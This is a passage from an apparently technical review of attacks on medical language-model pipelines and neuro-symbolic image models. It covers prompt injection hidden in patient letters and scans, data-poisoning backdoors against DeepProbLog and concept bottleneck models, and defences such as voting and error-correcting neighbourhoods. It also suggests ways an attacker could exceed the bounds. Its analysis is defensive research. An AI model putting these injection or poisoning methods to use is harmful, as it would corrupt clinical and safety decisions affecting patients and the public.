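Each group had only ten clips, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but accuracy fell for every model, whether the attack inserted false bleeding or hid real bleeding. Inserting false bleeding was easier than hiding real bleeding for Gemini 1.5 Pro and Qwen 2.5-VL. Even without an attack, both models reported bleeding in more than a quarter of the clean clips, which may explain the difference.

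Zhang and colleagues then asked the models to assess the blood's colour, flow, source and quantity before giving a verdict. These assessments resemble a layer of named concepts, which the attack corrupted. GPT-o4-mini-high's accuracy fell from 73% to 37% on flow, from 73% to 33% on quantity, and from 73% to 37% on the verdict.

The researchers conclude that the overlay disrupts perception rather than only overriding the final decision. The written findings are weak evidence for this, because the overlay could lead a model to the answer "no bleeding" first, and the model could then generate findings to match. A symbolic engine would receive the same false findings either way.

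None of these image or text experiments passed the false findings on to a fixed score or rule set. Roeschl and colleagues tested a complete pipeline, but without an attacker. The success rates above therefore do not show how often an attack would change a treatment recommendation. Suppose an attack erases hypertension in half of the patients who have it, and a fifth of those patients have exactly two points, not counting sex. If the attack's success is unrelated to the score, the recommendation disappears for a tenth of the patients with hypertension. An attacker who can choose the patients would change the recommendation much more often by picking those at the threshold.

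### Who would gain and how they could get access

A company that sells anticoagulants would profit from inserted risk factors, and one that sells closure devices would profit from false contraindications to those drugs. An insurer could avoid paying for treatment by erasing risk factors. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* used 1,200 patient notes to test attacks with similar aims. The attacks were meant to make language models prescribe ibuprofen more often, order unnecessary scans and discourage vaccination against COVID-19.

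Hospitals could also have a motive. According to the American Heart Association, the 2026 performance measures are suitable for public reporting and for linking payment to quality. One measure is whether patients with an indication for an anticoagulant receive it, excluding those for whom a clinician considers it inappropriate. If software supplied this information, a hospital could improve its result without treating more patients by erasing risk factors or inserting contraindications in the records of untreated patients.

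Clusmann and colleagues also mention blackmailers, malicious insiders and political actors engaged in cyber warfare. These attackers may not care which patient receives the wrong treatment, since any visible failure would serve their purpose.

Someone who can already edit the hospital's records has little need for an adversarial image or a hidden instruction, because they can change the diagnosis directly and mislead doctors as well as software. The attacks in this section are more useful to outsiders who supply material to the hospital. Scans from an external practice may arrive on a CD or through a shared server, and patients bring letters from other doctors. Clusmann and colleagues note that a malicious browser extension could also alter a prompt on its way to an external AI provider. For surgical video, Zhang and colleagues consider the connection between the endoscope and the model the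 most likely point of attack.

Prompt injection requires no access to the model's weights, so it is more practical than a gradient-based pixel attack. A hospital can still stop it through the way it prepares documents. Roeschl and colleagues converted the letters to text by optical character recognition, which works from the visible page and should therefore miss white text on a white background. A system that copies the text stored in the file would pass the hidden words to the model. The researchers also checked the converted text by hand, which a hospital is unlikely to do routinely for every letter.

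Another version of their system explains each item of the score with passages retrieved from medical publications, instead of definitions written by experts. An attacker who inserted a false document among those publications could change what counts as hypertension without changing the patient's letter. *When Agentic LLMs Trust Poisoned Tools* studies a related attack, in which a language model has to choose between a genuine guideline and an altered one.

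*Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine*, a 2026 review, classifies both the fabricated details in the study by Omar, Sorin and colleagues and the hidden instructions in cancer images as unlike real-world conditions, because both involve intentional misrepresentation. This objection is fair if the tests are meant to predict errors in everyday use. It is weaker as a judgement about security, because attackers misrepresent things on purpose. How realistic an attack is depends more on whether someone with a motive has access to the input.

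### What a reviewing clinician can catch

Clusmann and colleagues recommend that human experts check critical decisions, but they did not measure how many attacks this would stop. A radiologist who misses a faint instruction in a scan can still find the model's error, because the instruction does not hide the tumour. But the radiologist has to examine the scan itself, not just the model's report, so effective review requires much of the work that the model was supposed to save.

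A doctor reviewing the features extracted for the stroke score may notice a stroke the patient never had if they know the patient. To notice that hypertension is missing, they have to remember that it should be there. A system could help doctors catch inserted features by showing the sentence in the letter that supports each one. This would expose a feature with no basis in the letter, but not a false diagnosis that someone had written into the letter.

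Doctors' scores are also an unreliable standard for comparison. In the Berlin records, doctors tended to underestimate the patients' risk, and their HAS-BLED scores agreed with the experts' scores slightly less than chance would predict. Doctors had documented a HAS-BLED score for only 20.1% of the patients with atrial fibrillation. Roeschl and colleagues suggest that time pressure, outdated scores and imperfect memory of the definitions may explain the errors. The doctors' scores reflect routine work, so a doctor who has time to review a specific warning would probably do better.

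An exploratory part of the study shows how a false warning caused by an attack could be mistaken for a useful one. The researchers compared one version of the pipeline with the treating doctors' decisions for 142 patients. The pipeline correctly identified 11 patients who should have been offered an anticoagulant and two who might not have needed one. Both the pipeline and the doctors missed two further patients who should have had the drug, so agreement between them did not guarantee a correct decision. If an attacker erased hypertension from the 68-year-old man's record, the pipeline would flag him along with the two patients who might not have needed the drug. His doctor would have to check the original letter or measure his blood pressure to find the error.

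## Hidden triggers in an image reader that feeds a logic program

The attacks in the last three sections alter an input to a trained model. A backdoor attack begins earlier, in the training data. Suppose a carmaker buys labelled street photographs from an outside supplier. The supplier pastes a small white square onto one photograph in ten and labels those photographs "stop", whatever the road looks like. A network trained on them can learn to drive normally but stop when a white square appears. It passes ordinary tests because the test photographs contain no square, but anyone who puts a white square in front of the camera can halt the car.

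An ordinary network can link the square directly to the answer, but in DeepProbLog the square has to produce false symbols from which the fixed program derives "stop". Corallo and colleagues measured how much protection this provides.

### One image encoder, with and without rules

Each task has two models, trained with the same kind of image encoder and the same data. The first model adds an ordinary output layer, which learns to map the encoder's features to an answer. The second turns the features into probabilities for symbols and passes them to DeepProbLog. Any difference in robustness should therefore come from the logic rules.

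In three of the four tasks, the model also receives a second piece of information, the context, which the attacker cannot change:

- **Addition:** the image shows a handwritten digit, the context is a number from 0 to 9, and the answer is their sum.
- **Multiplication:** the inputs are the same, and the answer is their product.
- **Clothing:** the image shows a garment, and the context names a second item. The answer is the type of garment, and the rules allow only types that suit the same season as the second item and belong on a different part of the body.
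- **Driving:** the image shows a traffic scene from a dataset called SDDOIA. The network predicts 21 yes-or-no concepts, from which the rules derive whether to go forward, stop, turn left or turn right. This task has no context.

The four attacks differ in their triggers. BadNet adds a small fixed patch, and WaNet slightly warps the whole image. FTrojan faintly alters the image's frequency components, which spreads the change over all the pixels. ReFool blends in a reflection, like one on a window pane.

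Corallo and colleagues poisoned 10% of the training examples and repeated each experiment with five random seeds. In the targeted attacks, they gave every poisoned example the same false answer. In the untargeted attacks, they replaced each correct label with the next one, so a sum of 12 became 13. The attacker supplies data but does not control the training or know the model's architecture. Poisoning hardly affected accuracy on unaltered images in most experiments. DeepProbLog, for example, still got at least 98% right.

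### How many inputs one false symbol can redirect

Reachability measures how far the rules allow a targeted attack to go. Let z be the symbol that the network reports for a triggered image, c the context and t the attacker's target answer. With π(c) for the share of test inputs that have context c, the reachability of t is

R(t) = max over z of Σ over c of π(c) · 1[z and c give t]

The sum is the share of inputs on which one fixed false symbol z leads to the target. The maximum is that share for the attacker's best symbol.

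Three targets in the multiplication task show how much R can vary. Assume that the ten possible contexts are equally common.

- **Target 0:** if the network reads every triggered image as a 0, the product is 0 in all ten contexts, so R = 1.
- **Target 13:** no two digits have the product 13, so R = 0.
- **Target 24:** reading the image as a 3 works only when the context is 8. Reading it as a 4 works only with 6, a 6 only with 4, and an 8 only with 3. No other digit works at all. The best the attacker can do is one context in ten, so R = 0.1.

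R is about 0.1 for every possible target, because a fixed digit gives a particular sum with at most one context. A defender can calculate these values from the rules and the contexts without training a model. An attacker who knows the rules can do the same and choose the easiest target.

### Sums and products

In the addition task, BadNet, WaNet and ReFool had success rates of 0.840 to 0.999 against the ordinary network, but no attack exceeded 0.101 against DeepProbLog. The results for multiplication depended on the target, as the calculation predicts. The ranges below cover the same three attacks.

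| Target product | Reachability | Ordinary network | DeepProbLog |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.927–0.999 | 0.913–0.999 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.801–0.927 | 0.011–0.082 |
| 13 | 0 | 0.599–0.894 | 0.000 |
| 24 | 0.1 | 0.803–0.896 | 0.067–0.100 |
| 81 | 0.1 | 0.801–0.934 | 0.010–0.073 |

The lowest figure for the ordinary network, 0.599, has a standard deviation of 0.489 across the five seeds, which would result if the attack worked almost perfectly in three runs and failed in two.

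The poisoned examples for target 24 contradict each other under the rules. To make the label correct, the encoder would have to read the triggered image as a 6 when the context is 4 and as a 3 when the context is 8. When the context is 5, no reading makes the label correct. The encoder never receives the context, so it cannot switch between readings. The ordinary network's output layer does receive the context, so it can output 24 in every case.

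A simple check on the ordinary network's answers would provide part of this protection. It could reject 24 whenever the context is a number other than 3, 4, 6 or 8, which would limit the attack to four contexts in ten, compared with one in ten for DeepProbLog. When the task is addition, the same check would give no protection, because it would accept a sum of 9 in every context. DeepProbLog's advantage on that task comes from not giving the encoder the context.

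FTrojan failed against both models in the two arithmetic tasks, but its scores help interpret the other attacks' scores. On the ordinary network, it scored 0.010 for a target sum of 0, 0.102 for 9 and 0.059 for 13. With random digits and contexts, these are almost exactly the shares of inputs whose correct sum is 0, 9 or 13. The same holds for products, where FTrojan scored 0.190 for a target of 0, and 19 of the 100 combinations have that product. Corallo and colleagues define the success rate to exclude inputs whose correct answer is already the target, but the published figures seem to include them.

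The lowest scores in the table may therefore mean that the trigger had no effect. For example, WaNet's 0.010 for target 81 is what a useless trigger would score. For a target sum of 9, a useless trigger and a perfectly learned one would both score about 0.1. The main comparison still holds because the ordinary network's scores are far above these levels.

### Clothing and the choice of victim

The clothing rules are looser, and the attacks were more successful. Bags and trousers suit every season, and each is the only item in the data for its part of the body. A bag is therefore compatible with everything except another bag. With BadNet, the success rate against DeepProbLog was 0.816 for bags and 0.815 for trousers, compared with 0.588 for T-shirts and 0.567 for ankle boots. The ordinary network gave the target answer at a rate of at least 0.994 for all four items.

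If all contexts are assumed to be equally common, reachability is 0.9 for bags and 0.4 for T-shirts. With the contexts' actual, uneven frequencies, the values are 0.812 and 0.605. An attacker who assumed equal frequencies would have underestimated the attack on T-shirts, and a defender would have relied on a limit of 0.4 that BadNet exceeded.

The averages also combine contexts with very different results. The T-shirt trigger worked on at least 99.7% of inputs when the second item was a pair of trousers, a sandal, a sneaker or a bag, but never worked with the other six items. The rules did not make the trigger less reliable where the target was possible, so an attacker who can choose when to use the trigger would succeed almost every time.

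### Driving

All 21 driving concepts come from the image, which the attacker controls, so reachability is 1 if at least one combination of concepts leads to the target and 0 otherwise. The table lists the success rates for BadNet.

| Target | Ordinary network | DeepProbLog |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | 0.979 | 0.973 |
| Stop | 0.979 | 0.984 |
| No action | 0.996 | 0.993 |
| Forward and stop | 0.997 | 0.000 |

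The rules forbid both going forward and stopping, so no trigger can produce that answer. They gave almost no protection against the other three targets. "No action" never occurs in the original data, but DeepProbLog learned it from the poisoned examples because the rules permit it. FTrojan and ReFool gave similar results. WaNet was weaker, with success rates of about 0.5 for the three possible targets, but DeepProbLog was no safer overall than the ordinary network. For "forward", WaNet's success rate was 0.585 against DeepProbLog and 0.512 against the ordinary network, though results varied enough between seeds that the difference may be due to chance.

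The one clear benefit is also easy to get without a logic program, since a single line of code after an ordinary network could reject any answer that contains both "forward" and "stop". The dangerous targets are answers that look sensible, such as "forward" when a pedestrian is crossing, and neither the rules nor such a check can detect that they are false.

### Attacks that accept any wrong answer

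The next table gives the success rates of the untargeted attacks. In each cell, the ordinary network's rate comes first and DeepProbLog's second.

| Task | BadNet | WaNet | ReFool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.984 / 0.926 | 0.556 / 0.864 | 0.820 / 0.832 |
| Multiplication | 0.798 / 0.516 | 0.833 / 0.006 | 0.912 / 0.127 |
| Clothing | 0.997 / 0.783 | 0.983 / 0.738 | 0.976 / 0.763 |
| Driving | 0.946 / 0.957 | 0.441 / 0.429 | 0.832 / 0.815 |

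Addition lost nearly all its protection. If the network reads each triggered digit as the next one up, every sum rises by one, whatever the context. The poisoned labels are these higher sums, so they fit the rules except when the triggered digit is a 9, which has no next digit.

On the addition task, DeepProbLog did clearly worse than the ordinary network against WaNet. The backdoor may have been easier for DeepProbLog to learn, since it only had to learn a shift among ten digits, while the ordinary network had to learn one among all the possible sums. The gap depends on the strength of the trigger. When Corallo and colleagues doubled the warp in a separate test, the rates were 0.858 for the ordinary network and 0.881 for DeepProbLog.

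Multiplication resisted the attack much better than addition. The researchers attribute this to the large number of possible answers, but the way they changed the labels probably matters more. Adding one to a product rarely gives a number that could result from changing one digit. For example, 3 × 4 = 12 becomes 13, which no digit times 4 can produce. An attacker who knew the rules could instead label each poisoned example with the product for the next digit, so that 3 × 4 became 16. These labels would be as consistent as the ones for addition, and multiplication would probably lose its resistance.

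### Signs that the encoder learned the trigger

A low success rate could mean that the encoder ignored the trigger or that the rules blocked its effect, and several results suggest the second explanation. When Corallo and colleagues plotted the encoder's internal features, triggered images formed a separate group in DeepProbLog with 1% of the data poisoned, a lower share than in the ordinary network. The group became tighter as they poisoned more data.

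A cluster of triggered images in a plot shows only that the encoder separates them from other images. The results for individual contexts are stronger evidence because they show which digits the network predicted. A target sum of 0 is possible only when the context is 0 and the attack makes the network predict a 0. The attack succeeded on 96.6% of inputs in that context, but the overall rate was low because the target was impossible in the other nine.

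For a target product of 24, the success rates were 0.137 with context 3, 0.331 with 4, 0.367 with 6 and 0.144 with 8. These figures are also the shares of triggered images that the network read as an 8, a 6, a 4 and a 3, respectively. They add up to 0.98, so the network misread almost every triggered image as one of the four digits that can give a product of 24, but the attack succeeded only about a tenth of the time overall.

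A test with less poisoned data fits this explanation. For a target sum of 13, a trigger with no effect has a success rate of about 0.06. With 2% of the data poisoned, the ordinary network was still at 0.059, while DeepProbLog had risen to 0.084. With 5% poisoned, the ordinary network jumped to 0.972 and DeepProbLog reached its ceiling of about 0.1. The DeepProbLog model contains a working backdoor that its low success rate would hide. If someone later reused its digit reader in a program with different rules, the trigger could become effective.

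### When an attacker can exceed the limit

Reachability is an upper bound on the success rate if the trigger produces the same false symbol on every input, as Corallo and colleagues assume. The bound also holds if the symbol varies at random, because an average over several symbols cannot exceed the value for the best one. It fails if the symbol depends on the context.

An attacker could arrange this by planting several triggers. One patch might make the model read a digit as a 3, and another might make it read a digit as a 4. If the attacker knows the context when using the trigger, they can choose the patch that fits. The limit for a target product of 24 would then rise from 0.1 to 0.4, because four contexts have a suitable digit. For a target sum of 9, it would rise from 0.1 to 1. Corallo and colleagues did not test such an attack, and the attacker would have to plant up to ten triggers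 without spoiling the model.

To plant a patch that means "3", the attacker would label each poisoned sum as 3 plus the other digit, so that the examples don't contradict each other. *Towards Benchmarking the Robustness of Neuro-Symbolic Learning against Data Poisoning Backdoor Attacks* (Guranda, 2025), a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, supports the idea that such labels work. Guranda poisoned Logic Tensor Networks that learn to add two handwritten digits, labelling each poisoned pair as 1 plus the second digit. When the trigger was a white square of 6 × 6 pixels in the centre of the first image, the network read every triggered digit as a 1 and still got 95% of ordinary sums right.

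When both images had squares, the success rate fell to 0%. This rate measures how often the network reads the triggered images as 1s. The label 2 does not require that reading, since 0 and 2 also add up to 2. The model still gave the attacker's sum in 45% of cases. These results come from a single random seed, so they are preliminary.

In the study by Corallo and colleagues, by contrast, each task contains only one image that an attacker can alter. If a second image supplied the context, an attacker could put triggers on both and choose the two digits freely. The researchers also poisoned only the final answers. They note that an attacker who could falsify the labels of the intermediate symbols might get around the rules.

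### False attributes in the training labels

Lai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Deception in Explainable AI*, poison the intermediate labels in concept bottleneck models. Their attack, CAT, leaves the training photographs unchanged. For example, the attacker takes a photograph labeled as a gull, sets 20 of its 116 attribute labels to fixed values and changes the species label to "raven". After training on enough such examples, the part of the model that predicts the species learns to associate this pattern of attributes with ravens.

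The backdoor therefore lies mainly in the second stage of the model. Unlike DeepProbLog's rules, this stage learns from the poisoned data, so it has no rule that could prevent the model from predicting a target species. Inspecting the training photographs would not reveal the backdoor, because they contain no trigger.

The basic version of the attack picks the attributes that matter least for recognising the target species. If most attributes in the data are absent, it marks the chosen ones as present, and vice versa. A refined version, CAT+, builds the pattern one attribute at a time, each time picking the attribute and value most strongly associated with the target species in the training data.

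With 10% of the bird data poisoned, CAT+ succeeded 93.0% of the time, compared with 59.3% for CAT and 5.8% for attributes chosen at random. The model's accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from 80.7% to 75.5%, a drop that its owner might notice. With 2% poisoned, accuracy was still 80.3%, and CAT+ succeeded 77.7% of the time.

These figures are for one target species, and its high rate is a poor guide to the others. Lai and colleagues also report results for 50 target species with 10% of the data poisoned, where the success rate of CAT+ ranges from 0.03% to 95%. It averages about 34%, barely above the 31% for the basic version. The wide range also weakens their suggestion that longer attribute lists make a model easier to attack. They base this on a success rate of only 65% for animals with 85 attributes, but they report 96.7% on a fruit dataset with just 58 attributes.

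### From a list of attributes back to an image

Lai and colleagues obtained the 93% by writing the pattern directly into the list of predicted attributes. An attacker who could do that in a deployed system would have little need for a backdoor. A real attacker has to submit a photograph that makes the extractor predict all 20 values.

The researchers trained a second network to make such photographs. It alters each image slightly so that the predicted attributes match the pattern, with a penalty for visible changes. The whole process succeeded 53.3% of the time. This is the more realistic figure, but it depends on training the second network against the victim's own extractor, so the attacker needs access to the finished model as well as the training labels.

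Someone with that much access could also try to change the predicted species with an ordinary adversarial image, without poisoning anything. Measuring how much the backdoor adds would require training the same generator to make an unpoisoned model predict the target species. If that also worked on about half of the photographs, the poisoning would have gained the attacker little.

### Finding the pattern or outvoting it

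Lai and colleagues asked three computer vision experts to find 30 manipulated attribute lists among 60. They scored the experts with F1, which combines the share of manipulated lists found with the share of flagged lists that were manipulated. The experts scored 0.67, 0.34 and 0.06. The best score only matched what flagging all 60 lists would have achieved. One expert remarked that many of the unmanipulated lists also contained mistakes. As with the bird labels described earlier, such errors make a false attribute harder to notice.

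An automatic defence called Neural Cleanse also failed. For each class, it searches for the smallest image pattern that makes the model choose that class, and it treats an unusually small pattern as a sign of a backdoor. It flagged two species that were not the target and missed the one that was. This is unsurprising, since nobody had trained the model to respond to an image pattern.

Voting was more successful. In *Guarding the Gate*, Lai, Yang and colleagues (2024) divide the attributes into groups with similar meanings and train a separate classifier on each group. Each classifier votes for a species, and the species with the most votes wins. If all the trigger attributes fall into one group, they can corrupt only one vote. In a prototype test with 5% of the data poisoned, the success rate of CAT+ fell from 89.7% to 17.2% with four groups and to 20.1% with six.

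The method's guarantee covers only triggers below a certain size, and the 20-attribute trigger in the test is too large. Even if six classifiers all agree, an attacker who corrupts three of them can force a tie, and three attributes in different groups might be enough to do so. The measured reduction therefore depends on how the trigger's attributes happened to fall into the groups, and an attacker who knew the groups could spread them more evenly.

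## Correcting wrong attributes by keeping classes far apart

Voting weakened the backdoor in the bird attributes because corrupting one group of attributes was not enough to win a majority. The same idea can protect a system against altered images. If any two classes differ in several attributes, the system can misread one attribute and still find the right class, much as a reader recognises a word with one wrong letter. In *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Neural Probabilistic Circuits*, Chen and Zhao (2025) added this kind of repair to a concept bottleneck model called a neural probabilistic circuit, and named the result RNPC, with the R for "robust".

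### Neural probabilistic circuits

*Neural Probabilistic Circuits* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduced the original model. Its extractor predicts attributes with several possible values instead of yes-or-no concepts. The colour of a traffic sign, for example, might be red, blue or white, and the extractor gives each value a probability. A probabilistic circuit then predicts the class from the attributes.

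The circuit is a network of additions and multiplications that stores how often each combination of attributes occurs with each class. An algorithm can learn the circuit from data, but in the simplest version people write it by hand as a list of weighted rules. One rule might be "red, circle, slash, no entry", with a weight equal to the share of training images that fit it. Suppose 20% of the images fit this rule and another 30% are speed limits, which are red circles with a number. If the symbol on a red circle is unknown, the circuit divides the weight of the "no entry" rule by the total weight of the rules that still fit, which gives "no entry" a probability of 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4.

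Let a stand for a combination of values for K attributes. The probability of class y for image x is

P(y | x) = Σ P(y | a) · P(a₁ | x) · … · P(a_K | x)

The sum runs over all combinations a. It is the weighted sum from the first section, with the circuit's probability P(y | a) in place of the logic program's 1 or 0. The formula assumes that the attributes contain all the information in the image that matters for the class and are independent of each other given the image.

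Without an attack, the best version recognised 99.9% of German traffic signs, as did an ordinary network. On photographs of 50 kinds of animal, it got 87.3% right, compared with 93.4% for the ordinary network and 82.3% for a standard concept bottleneck model. The version with hand-written rules got 68.5% of the animals right.

### A limit on how far the class probabilities can move

Chen and Zhao measure the effect of an attack by the total variation distance between the probabilities before and after it. This is half the sum of the absolute changes:

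d(p, q) = ½ Σ |p − q|

If "red light" falls from 0.9 to 0.45, "no red light" rises from 0.1 to 0.55, and the distance is 0.45.

Their theorem states that the class probabilities can move no further than the attribute probabilities. Write x′ for an altered image within the budget, A for the whole combination of attributes and Aₖ for a single attribute. Then

E[max d(P(Y | x), P(Y | x′))] ≤ E[max d(P(A | x), P(A | x′))] ≤ Σₖ E[max d(P(Aₖ | x), P(Aₖ | x′))]

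Each maximum is over the altered images x′, and E is the average over the original images x.

The first inequality holds because the attack changes the probabilities of the combinations but not P(y | a). Each combination divides its probability among the classes in fixed proportions that add up to one. If an attack moves 0.1 from one combination to another, it can move at most 0.1 from one class to another, and it moves less if both combinations favour the same class. In the dashcam example, "red light" fell by 0.45 but "stop" fell by only 0.36, from 0.92 to 0.56. The second inequality relies on the independence assumption.

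A circuit therefore adds no vulnerability of its own, whereas a linear layer with large weights can amplify a small change in the concepts. The circuit can still be wrong. For unaltered images, Chen, Yu and colleagues prove that the model's error is at most the extractor's error plus twice the circuit's. The circuit's error drops out of the robustness theorem because it is the same before and after the attack. The robustness theorem does not cover systems that discard forbidden combinations and rescale the rest, as in the example of two digits that must add up to 5, because dividing by a small total can enlarge a change.

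The theorem also does not guarantee that the answer stays the same. If the two leading classes have probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49, a shift of just over 0.01 from one to the other reverses their order. The leading class is guaranteed to stay ahead only if its lead is more than twice the largest possible shift. A successful attack on an attribute usually raises the possible shift above half the lead. If "red" falls from 0.95 to 0.05, the class probabilities can shift by up to 0.9 under the theorem, which is enough to change almost any answer.

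### Distance and radius

RNPC tolerates large changes in a few attributes by using the gaps between classes. Chen and Zhao first collect the combinations that occur often enough in the data, which this section calls valid, and assign each to its most probable class. The distance between two classes is the smallest number of attributes in which a valid combination of one differs from a valid combination of the other. With d for the smallest distance between any two classes, the radius is

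r = ⌊(d − 1) / 2⌋

where the brackets mean rounding down. Engineers use the same formula for error-correcting codes, which repair messages damaged in transmission. If all valid messages differ in at least d places and at most r places change, the damaged message is still closer to the original than to any other valid message.

The radius is 0 when two classes differ in only one or two attributes. With a distance of 1, a single error can turn one valid combination into another, which the system cannot detect. With a distance of 2, a single error may leave a combination halfway between two classes. For example, (2, 0) differs in one place from both (0, 0) and (2, 2), so the system can detect the error but cannot tell which class is right. Correcting one error requires a distance of 3, and correcting two requires a distance of 5.

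RNPC gives each class a neighbourhood, which contains its valid combinations and all the invalid ones within r changes of them. It then computes a score for each class:

Φ(y | x) = Σ P(A in the neighbourhood of c | x) · Σ P(y | a)

The first sum runs over the classes c, and the second over the valid combinations a of class c. Dividing the scores by their total turns them into probabilities. The extractor and the circuit are the same as in the original model, so only this last calculation is new.

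### A worked example with one attacked attribute

Suppose a system has three attributes, each of which can be 0, 1 or 2. The only valid combination is (0, 0, 0) for class A and (2, 2, 2) for class B. These differ in all three attributes, so the distance is 3 and the radius is 1.

An image belongs to class A, and for each attribute, the extractor gives the value 0 a probability of 0.9 and the value 2 a probability of 0.1. An attacker then swaps these two probabilities for the first attribute.

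The circuit has to give class probabilities even for combinations that are absent from the training data, such as (2, 0, 0). Suppose it happens to rely on the first attribute for all of these combinations, giving class A a probability of 0.8 if that attribute is 0 and 0.2 if it is 2.

| Combination | Before attack | After attack | Circuit's P(A) | Neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | 0.729 | 0.081 | 1 | A |
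| (2, 0, 0) | 0.081 | 0.729 | 0.2 | A |
| (0, 2, 0) and (0, 0, 2) | 0.162 | 0.018 | 0.8 | A |
| (0, 2, 2) | 0.009 | 0.001 | 0.8 | B |
| (2, 0, 2) and (2, 2, 0) | 0.018 | 0.162 | 0.2 | B |
| (2, 2, 2) | 0.001 | 0.009 | 0 | B |

The original model multiplies each combination's probability by the circuit's P(A) and adds up the results. This gives class A 0.89 before the attack and 0.27 after it, so the answer changes to B. RNPC instead adds up the probabilities in each neighbourhood. Class A has 0.729 + 0.081 + 0.162 = 0.97 before the attack and 0.081 + 0.729 + 0.018 = 0.83 after it. The attack moves most of the probability from (0, 0, 0) to (2, 0, 0), but both combinations are in A's neighbourhood, so the answer stays A.

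If the attacker reverses two attributes, the neighbourhood of B receives a probability of 0.83 and RNPC confidently gives the wrong answer. Two false values do less damage if they don't support the same class. The combination (1, 1, 0) lies in neither neighbourhood, so its probability counts for neither class.

### A guarantee that does not separate the two models

Chen and Zhao also compare the two models mathematically. They assume that the extractor adds random noise, so that no change within the budget can raise or lower the probability of an attribute value by more than a factor of e^ε. They show that RNPC's class probabilities change by at most α = e^(Kε) − 1, and give a limit of N · α / 2 for the original model, where N is the number of possible combinations. With five digits, N is 100,000, so the original model appears far more vulnerable.

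This gap comes from a loose calculation. The noise assumption limits the change in each combination's probability to α times that probability, and these probabilities add up to one. The total variation distance for the original model is therefore at most α / 2, however many combinations there are. Chen and Zhao describe a case where their larger limit is supposed to be exact, but it requires a combination to rise from zero probability to a positive one, which the assumption rules out. The evidence for RNPC therefore has to come from the distances between classes and from experiments.

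### Results on digits, faces and signs

Chen and Zhao tested both models on four datasets. Two contain images of three or five handwritten digits joined together, and the answer is the sum of the digits. The third contains computer-generated faces in ten groups, and the fourth contains German traffic signs.

| Data | Attributes | Distance | Radius | Original model, no attack | RNPC, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
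| Three digits | 3 | 3 | 1 | 99.32% | 99.37% |
| Five digits | 5 | 5 | 2 | 99.40% | 99.51% |
| Faces | 8 | 4 | 1 | 99.95% | 99.95% |
| Traffic signs | 4 | 3 | 1 | 99.57% | 99.49% |

The repair barely reduced accuracy on unaltered images. It also saved time, because RNPC queries the circuit only for the valid combinations. On the five-digit test images, RNPC took 8.6 seconds instead of 16.5.

The main attack used 50 steps of projected gradient descent against one attribute at a time. At a budget of 0.11, or about 28/255 of the brightness range, the extractor got the attacked digit wrong almost every time. On five-digit sums, the original model's accuracy fell below 40%, while RNPC's stayed above 80%. The two models share the same trained extractor and circuit, so the difference must come from RNPC's new calculation.

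RNPC's advantage was largest when the number of attacked digits was within the radius, and tended to shrink when more digits were attacked. Its accuracy was up to 45% higher than the best alternative's with one attacked digit out of three, and 37% higher with two out of five. On the faces, the original model was already as robust as RNPC, perhaps because its circuit happened to assign most unseen combinations to the right group.

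Both models also kept close to 100% accuracy on three-digit sums and faces under the Carlini and Wagner attack. This is weaker evidence, because the attack minimizes its changes to the input, which probably leaves the true value scored just below the wrong one, and because Chen and Zhao ran it for only 10 steps per search.

Chen and Zhao compared the circuit models with a standard concept bottleneck model and a deep concept reasoner, which learns logical rules over its concepts. The original circuit model did better than both on the digits and faces, and they attribute this to the circuit. But the circuit models have a separate small network for each attribute, while the standard bottleneck model has one network for all its concepts. An attack on one concept could therefore damage the others more easily in the bottleneck model, whether or not a circuit predicts the class.

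### When an attack on one attribute damages others

On the traffic signs, RNPC did no better than the original model, and both models' lead over the others shrank as the budget grew. Attacking any one attribute also made the extractor much worse at recognising the others. With a radius of 1, the repair fails once a second attribute is wrong.

Chen and Zhao suggest that the extractor had learned accidental connections between attributes. Every diamond-shaped sign in the data is white, so the colour network can use the diamond shape as evidence of white. An attack that disturbs the shape then changes the reported colour too. These false values arise inside the extractor, before any rule applies, unlike in the digit example, where a constraint made the second digit wrong.

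Yang, Han and Zhang (2021) explain this spread geometrically in *Attack Transferability Characterization for Adversarially Robust Multi-label Classification*. Suppose detectors for "white" and "diamond" compute their scores from the same two image features, with weights (1, 0) for "white" and (0.8, 0.6) for "diamond". An attack that lowers the first feature by 0.5 lowers the "white" score by 0.5 and the "diamond" score by 0.4. If the "diamond" weights were (0, 1), the "diamond" score would not change. The more closely the weights align, the more labels a single change can flip. Yang and colleagues point out that this creates a dilemma, because learning which labels occur together also makes a classifier more accurate on ordinary data.

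An attacker can also control how far the changes spread. *Towards Effective Multi-Label Recognition Attacks via Knowledge Graph Consistency* (2022) describes an attack that changes the chosen labels and uses a second term to hold the others fixed. Against RNPC, an attacker would instead push several attributes towards the same wrong class.

The effect of shared features is clearest in a related defence, error-correcting output codes. Each class has a string of bits, and a network predicts each bit. The bits have no meaning to a person. For example, one bit might separate cats, ships and frogs from the other classes. *Improved Robustness Against Adaptive Attacks With Ensembles and Error-Correcting Output Codes* (Philippon and Gagné, 2023) used 16 bits for ten classes of small colour photographs. Any two strings differed in at least eight bits, so the code could correct up to three errors.

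They attacked the final answer with a budget of 0.031 and varied how many bit predictors shared their early layers:

| Bit predictors that share early layers | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| groups of four | 88.5% | 1.4% |
| pairs | 87.5% | 7.1% |
| none | 85.8% | 26.4% |

All three versions had the same code and could correct the same number of errors. When predictors shared layers, the attacks most often flipped eight bits, enough to turn one class's string into another's. The radius therefore measures how many errors a system can correct, but not how hard it is for an attacker to cause more. Separate networks don't fully solve the problem, since RNPC already has them and the attack still spread on the traffic signs.

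Chen and Zhao reduced the spread with adversarial training. In each round, they attacked a randomly chosen attribute and trained the extractor on both the altered and the original images. An attack might stop the network from detecting "white" in an image that is still labeled "diamond", so training on that image weakens the network's association between the two attributes. After this training, an attack on one attribute did much less damage to the others, and both circuit models outperformed the other models at every budget. But the other models do not seem to have received the same training, so part of this lead may come from the training alone.

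Philippon and Gagné trained each bit predictor on attacks against that predictor, which raised accuracy under attack from 26.4% to 41.6%. Accuracy under attack was 34.2% when they instead trained all the predictors on the same attacks against the whole system.

### Combinations chosen to be far apart

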